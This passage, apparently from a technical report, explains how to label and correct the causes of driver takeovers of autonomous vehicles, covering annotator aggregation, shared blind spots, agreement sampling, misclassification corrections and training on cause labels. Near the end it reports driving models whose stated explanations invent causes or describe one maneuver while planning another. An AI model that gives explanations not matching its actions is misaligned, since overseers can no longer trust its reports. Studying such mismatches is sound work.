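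1. Start with a guess for each event based on the votes. If two of three annotators chose "sensor fault", give that cause a probability of two thirds.
2. Treat these guesses as correct, and calculate how common each cause is and how often each annotator gives each label to events with each cause.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each cause for every event.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

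The calculation in step 3 is:

probability of a cause ∝ how common it is × the probability that each annotator would give their label if it were the true cause

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". For each cause, the probabilities for all the annotators are multiplied together, and the results are then scaled to add up to 1 across the causes.

Suppose three annotators choose between "sensor fault" and "planning fault", which are equally common. Their accuracies are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, whichever cause is true. The most accurate annotator chooses "sensor fault" and the other two choose "planning fault". If the cause was a sensor fault, the probability of these labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it was a planning fault, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of a sensor fault is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, so the most accurate annotator's label is more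 likely to be right than the majority's.

The answer depends on the assumption that both causes were equally likely before labeling. If only one takeover in five involved a sensor fault, the two causes would be equally likely given the same three labels.

The method can also estimate whether an annotator makes one kind of mistake more often than another. This matters because annotators can differ widely in what they miss. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (Forster, Taljaard and colleagues, 2012), thirty physicians reviewed 319 poor outcomes in patients who had left the hospital and judged whether medical care had caused them. Pairs of physicians agreed little (median kappa 0.26). A closely related model estimated that individual physicians caught between 6% and 93% of the outcomes that care had caused.

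On average, the physicians missed 36% of the outcomes that were due to care and wrongly flagged 17% of the others, so a flag was stronger evidence than the lack of one. According to the model, an outcome flagged by 12 of the 30 physicians was more likely than not to be due to care, although a majority vote would have rejected it. With only three reviewers, all three had to flag an outcome before it was 95% certain to be due to care. Forster and colleagues add that a yes-or-no question may be the wrong one to ask, since care can contribute to an outcome by degrees.

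In a simulation from *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.7% of the true labels from three annotators per item, compared with 85.4% for majority voting. When the annotators' errors depended on the true category, the figures were 88.1% and 79.4%. These conditions were favorable because the simulated annotators made their mistakes independently.

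The method needs enough annotators to label the same interventions. With two annotators and two causes, the data provide three independent frequencies for estimating five unknowns, which are the share of interventions due to the first cause and two error rates for each annotator. With three annotators, there are seven frequencies and seven unknowns, which is just enough.

### When the annotators share a blind spot

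Dawid and Skene's method assumes that, for events with the same true cause, one annotator's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Reviewers who watch the same clip break this assumption because they all miss whatever it leaves out, such as a child at the kerb. If two causes are equally likely beforehand and three reviewers, each with an estimated accuracy of 0.9, choose the same one, the method gives that cause a probability of 99.9%. But all three labels rest on the same clip, so they aren't independent evidence.

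The method can also attribute errors to the wrong person. Suppose three reviewers give identical labels to 100 takeovers, using two different causes, and the safety driver disagrees with them on 30. Because the reviewers always agree with each other, the method estimates that they are perfectly accurate and that the driver is 70% accurate, even if the driver was right every time.

Reviewers who have all watched a near miss will also tend to err in the same direction, because they know the outcome. Reviewers therefore have to label the causes without knowing the outcome, before anyone combines the labels.

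Better statistics can fix only part of this. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) give an example in which a method that assumes independence assigns a probability near 1 to the wrong label, even though it uses the correct accuracy for each annotator. They also prove that in some situations adding more annotators never removes the error. Their own models estimate how strongly the annotators' votes depend on one another, so they can discount redundant votes, but no calculation can show that a child was there if none of the annotators saw the child.

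Language models share many mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so using better models may not solve the problem.

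People should check a random sample of unanimous model labels, such as the 766 in *ReCast*. To catch mistakes that annotators share because they see the same evidence, the company also needs an annotator with different evidence, such as the driver or an engineer with the car's internal data.

### Keeping the whole spread of labels

All of these methods end with one label per event. Aroyo and Welty think this is the wrong goal, because disagreement contains information. They asked annotators whether sentences linked a drug to a disease. Everyone agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about one that said that, because antibiotics were scarce, DDT was used against the insects that spread typhus. That sentence only hints at the link. The disagreement shows that the sentence is vague, and a majority label would lose that information.

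Plank recommends publishing each annotator's labels, at least for part of a dataset, but acknowledges that errors are hard to separate from meaningful variation. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on data annotation from 2020 to 2025 and called the pressure toward a single answer a "consensus trap".

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* preserves disagreement about the causes of failure. Three experts independently marked the steps they thought had made 289 agent runs fail. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. The dataset ranks steps by how many experts marked them, so an engineer can start with those that all three marked. A step that only one expert marked could be a cause the others missed or a mistake. The count alone can't show which, but the experts' written reasons should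 help.

A developer can also train a model on the distribution of annotators' labels. If seven of ten annotators chose "sensor fault" and three chose "planning fault", the training target is 70% and 30% instead of a single label. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared this with training on majority labels for three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and classifying ambiguous photos. Training on the distribution reduced the distance between the model's predictions and the annotators' distribution by an average of 32% on a standard measure. Accuracy rose from 51.75% to 55.30% on the sentence task and was about the same on the others.

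*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports that using the spread of annotators' labels raised accuracy on a set of ambiguous images by 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points, beyond the gain from correcting the majority label.

If the training software accepts only one label per event, the developer can pick one annotator's label at random each time the event comes up. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that this gives the same target on average but makes training noisier.

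None of these experiments used cause labels. How polite a sentence sounds may have no single right answer, but the driver braked because of the child, whatever the reviewers think. When reviewers split 70/30 on a trigger, the split reflects their uncertainty about a fact, and both groups can be wrong. Training on the full spread of labels makes more sense for root causes, where a missing camera and an incomplete list of requirements can both be right.

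Cost is another obstacle. Aroyo and Welty needed about 15 annotators per sentence before the spread stabilized, although Singh and colleagues saw some benefit with an average of 6.7. Few companies will pay for that many labels on every takeover. But they can store the separate labels they already have for almost nothing, and then combine them differently later.

### Reporting agreement from before the discussion

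Agreement should be calculated from labels that annotators assigned independently, before any discussion or adjudication. Agreement measured after those steps no longer shows whether a new annotator with the same codebook would choose the same label. In *Reflective Computing* (2026), a second coder relabeled disputed items after seeing both sets of scores. The study uses this step as a quality check and estimates reliability only from the first round.

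In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 2,667 annotation tasks in research papers on language technology. They found that the papers often leave out how annotators resolved disagreements and how much they had agreed, which makes both hard to check.

### How many events to label twice

The margin of error on percent agreement is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the agreement and n is the number of events that two people labeled. For the 65% agreement on causes that Tang and colleagues found in 100 episodes, the margin is about 9 percentage points, so the true figure is plausibly between 56% and 74%. In *SWE-chat* (2026), two people labeled whether and how developers had objected to an agent's work, and they agreed on 80 of 90 messages, or 89%, with a range of about 82% to 95%.

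A company needs about 350 events to estimate an agreement rate of around 65% to within 5 points, and about 970 to estimate it to within 3 points. Labeling 350 events a second time takes about 18 hours at three minutes per clip. If kappa is around 0.55, as it may have been in Tang and colleagues' study, a company could estimate it to within about 0.06 with 350 events, compared with 0.12 with 100.

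The sample of takeovers labeled twice should be random and include some that the first annotator considered routine. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, point out that researchers pay little attention to whether the items they label twice represent the rest. The sample should also cover many drivers and days, because ten similar takeovers by one driver provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

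A random sample of 350 takeovers would include only about 14 examples of a cause behind 4% of takeovers. To measure agreement on a rare cause, the company can sample extra events that the first annotator labeled with it, without telling the second annotator why those events were chosen, and then weight the results by each label's share of the log. Suppose a common label covers 90% of the log with 80% agreement, and a rare one covers 10% with 50% agreement. If the company checks equal numbers of each, the raw agreement is 65%, while the correct figure for the whole log is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50%, or 77%.

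## What do wrong labels do to the training and statistics built on them?

The two reviewers in the confusion table watched the same 200 takeovers, but one attributed 33% of them to planning faults and the other 23%. A company usually has only one set of labels, so it can't see this gap. It reports the share its labels give, and it may train the driving software on the takeovers labeled as planning faults. Label errors distort both the statistics and the training, but the statistics are easier to correct.

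### From the true share to the observed share

Suppose a company wants to know how many takeovers followed a policy failure, meaning that the driving software had the information it needed and still chose the wrong action. Two rates describe how its annotators err. Sensitivity is the share of true policy failures that they label as policy failures. Specificity is the share of all other takeovers that they correctly label as something else. Then:

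observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

The first term covers the failures that the annotators caught, and the second covers the other takeovers that they mistook for failures.

In this invented example, the company compares two systems. Policy failures cause 40% of the takeovers in both, but takeovers usually end without incident in one system and in near misses in the other.

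| | Quiet system | Near-miss system |
|---|---|---|
| True share of policy failures | 40% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Failures labeled as failures | 36% | 36% |
| Other takeovers labeled as failures | 6% | 24% |
| Observed share | 42% | 60% |

The annotators' labeling errors account for the whole difference of 18 percentage points. Specificity is lower for the second system because reviewers who have just watched a near miss are quicker to blame the software.

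The same formula shows that annotators tend to overstate rare causes. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.9, a cause behind 2% of takeovers appears to be behind 11.6%, because annotators wrongly assign it to one in ten of the other takeovers. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes this pattern for language models that label online content. Labels overstate the true share when it is below a certain point and understate it when it is above that point, which is 50% for the quiet system and 80% for the near-miss system.

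### Why errors that depend on the outcome are worse

If annotators made errors at the same rates for both systems, a comparison would still show which system was worse. With sensitivity and specificity at 0.9 for both, true shares of 40% and 20% would appear as 42% and 26%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 16. Epidemiologists call errors at equal rates non-differential misclassification. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, it usually makes an effect look smaller than it is, with some exceptions.

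When labeling error rates depend on how the event ended, the labels can show a difference between systems where none exists, as in the table, or reverse a real one. Suppose engineers improve the near-miss system until policy failures cause only 30% of its takeovers. The labels would still attribute 55% of its takeovers to policy failures, against 42% for the quiet system, so the better system would look worse by 13 percentage points.

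Comparisons over time have the same weakness. If a company fits stronger brakes, more takeovers will end without incident, and reviewers will blame the software less often. The observed share could fall from 60% toward 42% even if the planner hasn't changed, and the planning team might mistakenly take credit for the drop.

Labeling more takeovers does not help, because systematic errors of this kind would remain even in an infinitely large study, as EFSA notes.

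### Correcting the counts

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, which solves the formula for the true share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the quiet system this gives 0.32/0.8, and for the near-miss system 0.20/0.5. Both come to 40%.

The correction works only with the right error rates for each system. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, advise estimating these rates separately for each group in a comparison, unless there is reason to think they are equal. If the company used the average specificity of 0.75 for both systems, it would get 26% and 54%, a gap of 28 points, compared with 18 points in the uncorrected labels.

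Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. Two language models answered biology questions from a standard test, and a third model judged whether each answer was correct. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate than the second, but the judge was much worse at grading the first model's answers. The judge's raw labels put the first model 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that ruled out a tie. With separate error rates, the interval no longer ruled out a tie, but it ran from about −64 to +53 points because the judge's labels on the first model's answers were little better than guesses.

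A newer method that Fiedler tested, called PPI++, handles poor labels better. It starts from the true share in a checked sample, and uses the annotators' labels only to adjust for how that sample differs from the full log:

estimated share = true share in the sample + λ × (labeled share in the log − labeled share in the sample)

The weight λ is smaller when the labels are less accurate. Suppose engineers check 100 takeovers of the near-miss system and find that 40 were policy failures. Reviewers had labeled 58 of those 100 as failures, compared with 60% in the whole log. With a λ of 0.5, which is about right for these error rates, the estimate is 40% plus half of the 2-point difference, or 41%. On the biology questions, this method correctly put the first model ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

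### How the company can measure its error rates

Both corrections need a sample of takeovers whose true causes are known. For policy failures, an engineer could again establish the cause from the car's internal data, without seeing the ending. Edwards and colleagues suspect that few epidemiologists correct their figures mainly because they lack such checks.

The checked sample has to be fairly large. Suppose the company labels 1,000 takeovers of the near-miss system and checks 100 of them. The variance formula from Edwards and colleagues gives a margin of error of about 18 points either way on the corrected 40%. For the quiet system, the margin is about 8 points. With 1,000 checks, the margin for the near-miss system also falls to about 8 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the checks, so labeling another 10,000 takeovers would hardly reduce it.

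Edwards and colleagues give an example of how wrong labels affect estimates for a rare condition. Among 225 pregnant women in an East African study, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The estimate of the test's specificity came from only 32 women without HIV, one of whom had tested positive.

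The company should also choose the checked takeovers at random within each type of ending. If it checked only clear, quiet clips and measured a specificity of 0.9, its correction would move the near-miss system's figure from 60% to 62.5%, further from the truth. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* also warns about samples that leave out the harder items.

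Real systems have both quiet takeovers and near misses, so the company would correct the two groups separately and then combine them. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, on vibration alarms from industrial machines, takes this approach. Its human reviewers raised false alarms in 57.9% of cases on a blind test of the hardest recordings. The study assumed a false-alarm rate of 15% to 30% for a pool that mixed hard and easy recordings, and 5% to 10% for clear-cut pools. It reports results across these ranges because nobody had measured the exact rate in each pool.

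A company with no checked sample can still estimate a range by assuming error rates. If reviewers label 60% of takeovers as policy failures, and the company believes that their sensitivity is 0.9 and their specificity is between 0.6 and 0.9, the true share lies between 40% and 62.5%. Reporting that range, though it is wide, is more honest than reporting only the 60%.

A label's count can't be corrected for errors if annotators never use the label. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated judge that checked the work of AI agents handling customer transactions. In one batch, the judge reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. An observed share of zero gives a corrected share of zero or less, whatever the error rates. Likewise, if no reviewer writes "no side camera" because no clip shows what such a camera would have recorded, the count for that cause is zero and can't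 be corrected.

### Which takeovers should the software learn from?

The error rates also determine what share of a training set is labeled correctly. Of the takeovers labeled as policy failures, 86% (36 of 42) really are policy failures in the quiet system, compared with 60% (36 of 60) in the near-miss system. Medical statisticians call this share the positive predictive value, as *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains. If a developer trains on the near-miss system's labeled failures, two in five examples "correct" something that wasn't a mistake in the driving policy.

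Some methods don't label the causes of interventions and accept all such errors. *DTCCL* (2025), a method for autonomous buses, treats each disengagement as a policy failure and the driver's action as the better choice. If a driver braked to let a friend on, the policy would be trained to stop there.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) points out that even a justified intervention shows the learner that a behavior should not continue, but not what should replace it. A cause label can suggest a replacement, as "following too closely" suggests keeping a longer distance, but a wrong label suggests the wrong one.

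The overseer's action is not always better than the robot's, either. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots and stepped in when a robot was failing or making too little progress. The researchers used a near-optimal reference to compare each human action with what the robot had been about to do. The human action was better in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the person. A developer can therefore trust that something was wrong without assuming that the overseer's next movement is worth copying.

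### Finding the start of the cause automatically

In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing the reason for a takeover improves training, using robotaxi takeovers in Beijing and Guangzhou. A program, rather than a human labeler, looks for the moment when another road user did something that the driving software had rarely met in its training.

The program works in four steps:

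1. A prediction model learns how other road users moved in the software's past training.
2. For each object near the car, the model generates 1,000 guesses about where it will be one second later.
3. If the object's real position has a probability below 0.01% given those guesses, its behavior counts as unfamiliar.
4. The cause starts at the first unfamiliar moment before the takeover and ends at the takeover itself. If there is no such moment, the program classifies the takeover as "casual" and drops it.

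Zhou and colleagues checked the fourth step with two sets of test cases. For casual takeovers, they sampled 2,400 frames of normal driving and treated each as if a driver had taken over for no reason. The program correctly found no cause in 2,221 of them, or 92.5%. When it ignored objects more than 20 meters away, it made 7 mistakes. For takeovers that were not the driving policy's fault, they scattered garbage on a simulated road, and a second program simulated a driver who noticed the garbage and stopped. The main program correctly found no policy-related cause in 568 of 600 frames, or 94.7%.

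These figures measure only specificity, so a program that called every takeover casual would score 100% on both tests. The paper shows examples in which the method found the right cause, such as a pedestrian who suddenly sped up, but does not report how often it did so. None of the 2,400 frames were real takeovers.

The training results are indirect evidence that the labeling method often found a useful starting point. Zhou and colleagues rebuilt 100 cases of a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road and 100 cases of a sudden cut-in. They trained the software on fewer than 5% of these cases, then tested it on all 200. The practice runs replayed the recorded traffic, but once the cause began, the other road user could also react to the car and behave differently. A test run passed if the car neither collided nor got stuck.

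| Training | Crossing: passed | Crossing: collided | Cut-in: passed | Cut-in: collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replays of the recording, no reason | 55% | 45% | 58% | 42% |
| Random start for the cause | 49% | 12% | 50% | 35% |
| Start identified by the program | 82% | 0% | 81% | 6% |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison, because the training differed only in when the cause was supposed to start. Results were over 30 points worse with the wrong start. The car also became too cautious, as the version with random starts got stuck in 39% of the crossing tests. Software that learns to be careful at the wrong moment can avoid many collisions because it hardly moves.

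Zhou and colleagues also tried fixed starting points. Training brought almost no improvement when they marked the cause as starting at the takeover, because the mistake had happened earlier. Choosing an earlier point did not always help. Developers therefore have a strong reason not to assume that the cause began at the logged time of the takeover.

All the driving tests took place in the CARLA simulator, where the software had also learned to drive, so the pass rates may not carry over to real roads. The method also counts only unfamiliar situations as causes. If the software handles a common situation badly, the program will label the takeover casual, and the tests don't cover that case.

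### Putting the reason into words

A model can also be taught to state the cause of an intervention. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a driving model that writes a short sentence about what to do before it chooses a path. In a simulator, an expert program with complete information about the scene took over when the model was too slow to brake behind another car, when a collision was less than a second away, or when the car was stuck in traffic. The condition behind each takeover was known, so every cause label was correct. The researchers then rewrote the training sentences to match the cause. For an imminent collision, "Decelerate to stay behind" became "Stop now to avoid a collision".

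Adding the takeover data without this rewording raised the driving score from 84.79 to 86.22 out of 100. The reworded sentences raised it to 86.73, but the share of successful routes fell from 68.52% to 68.04%. Extending the sentences to the second before the takeover, when the expert had not yet acted, raised the score to 87.25 and the average time to collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds. Even perfect labels therefore added only about one point in total, less than the takeover data alone. The extra safety margin from the earlier warnings seems more useful than the gain from the rewording.

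Further rounds of training improved the score, but the time to collision stopped increasing after the first round. Gao and colleagues think this is probably because the expert had information that the model's front camera did not capture.

### Why a label cannot restore what nobody recorded

The child at the kerb is an extreme case of this problem because the cue is hidden. A reviewer of the forward video has only the information the driving software had, so a label can draw attention to something in the video but can't add a child the video doesn't show.

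A false explanation can teach a car the wrong rule, as in the invented example of 1,000 driving moments. The driver braked 50 times, always for a child, and 40 of those times the gap to the vehicle ahead happened to be short. A reviewer labels the 40 events "following too closely", and the developer trains the car to brake whenever the gap is that short. The gap was short in 500 of the 1,000 moments, so the car now brakes needlessly in 460 of them. It also fails to brake in the 10 moments when a child was there but the gap was long. The developer might have noticed that the driver usually ignored short gaps, but the label gave them a reason not to check.

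If the driver had said "child, right side", the developer would know to leave these 50 events out of training on following distance. The car still could not detect the child, but the developer could make it drive more slowly on school streets or add a camera. Once a camera covers the kerb, the driver's label also becomes useful for training, because it shows which part of the new footage matters.

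*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes cues the expert knows about, like the child, from noise that affects both the situation and the expert's action without the expert knowing. For example, a gust of wind can shift the car and the driver's hands together. The driver can't report this noise when asked.

A correct label can also do harm if the developer trains a model to state reasons. Suppose the training text for the braking clip is "brake because of the child", but the model's cameras show only a van. To reduce its training error, the model has to learn to mention children it can't detect. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which presents a driving model from NVIDIA, reports a related flaw in existing datasets of driving explanations. Annotators had watched whole clips, so some explanations cited events that had not yet happened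 when the car acted.

NVIDIA's annotators first listed possible causes from the two seconds before the decision, and only then watched the next six seconds to see what the car did. If nothing on their list explained the decision, they had to mark the cause "unobserved". *WorkDrive* (2026), which uses a model to explain driving near roadworks, likewise hides later frames when the model looks for causes. These datasets explain ordinary driving decisions rather than takeovers, but hiding later frames suits takeovers well too. If a model is trained to state its reasons, its training text should contain only what its sensors recorded, and the driver's account should go in a separate field.

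That rule keeps out false explanations only if annotators are willing to admit that they don't know. In *CASCADE*, Schmalfuss, Paschalidou and colleagues (2026) had experts spend between half an hour and two hours on each 20-second driving clip. The experts marked 335 causes as unknown because the video didn't show them. These made up 27% of the causes recorded for other road users' actions, but only 3% of those recorded for the recording car's own actions. Some of that difference is reasonable because the camera faces the same way as the car's driver. But the experts had no account from the driver, so some of the other 97% may be visible causes that they recorded in place of hidden ones. Schmalfuss and colleagues describe their labels as expert attributions, not verified causes.

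Even with good labels, a model can learn to produce explanations without learning the behavior they describe. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that training a model to imitate explanations left it prone to inventing causes that were not in the scene and to describing one maneuver while planning another. The developers added a training stage that rewarded the model when its stated reason matched its path.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) tested four driving models by changing their reasoning text and removing objects from the images. In two of the models, the path depended more on the presence and form of the reasoning text than on its meaning. Some models' explanations changed when an object was removed, but their driving didn't change to match. A developer who trains on the label "child at the kerb" therefore can't tell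 from the model's explanations whether it learned to slow down for the child. A better test is to simulate the same street with and without the child and check whether the car slows down only when the child is there.
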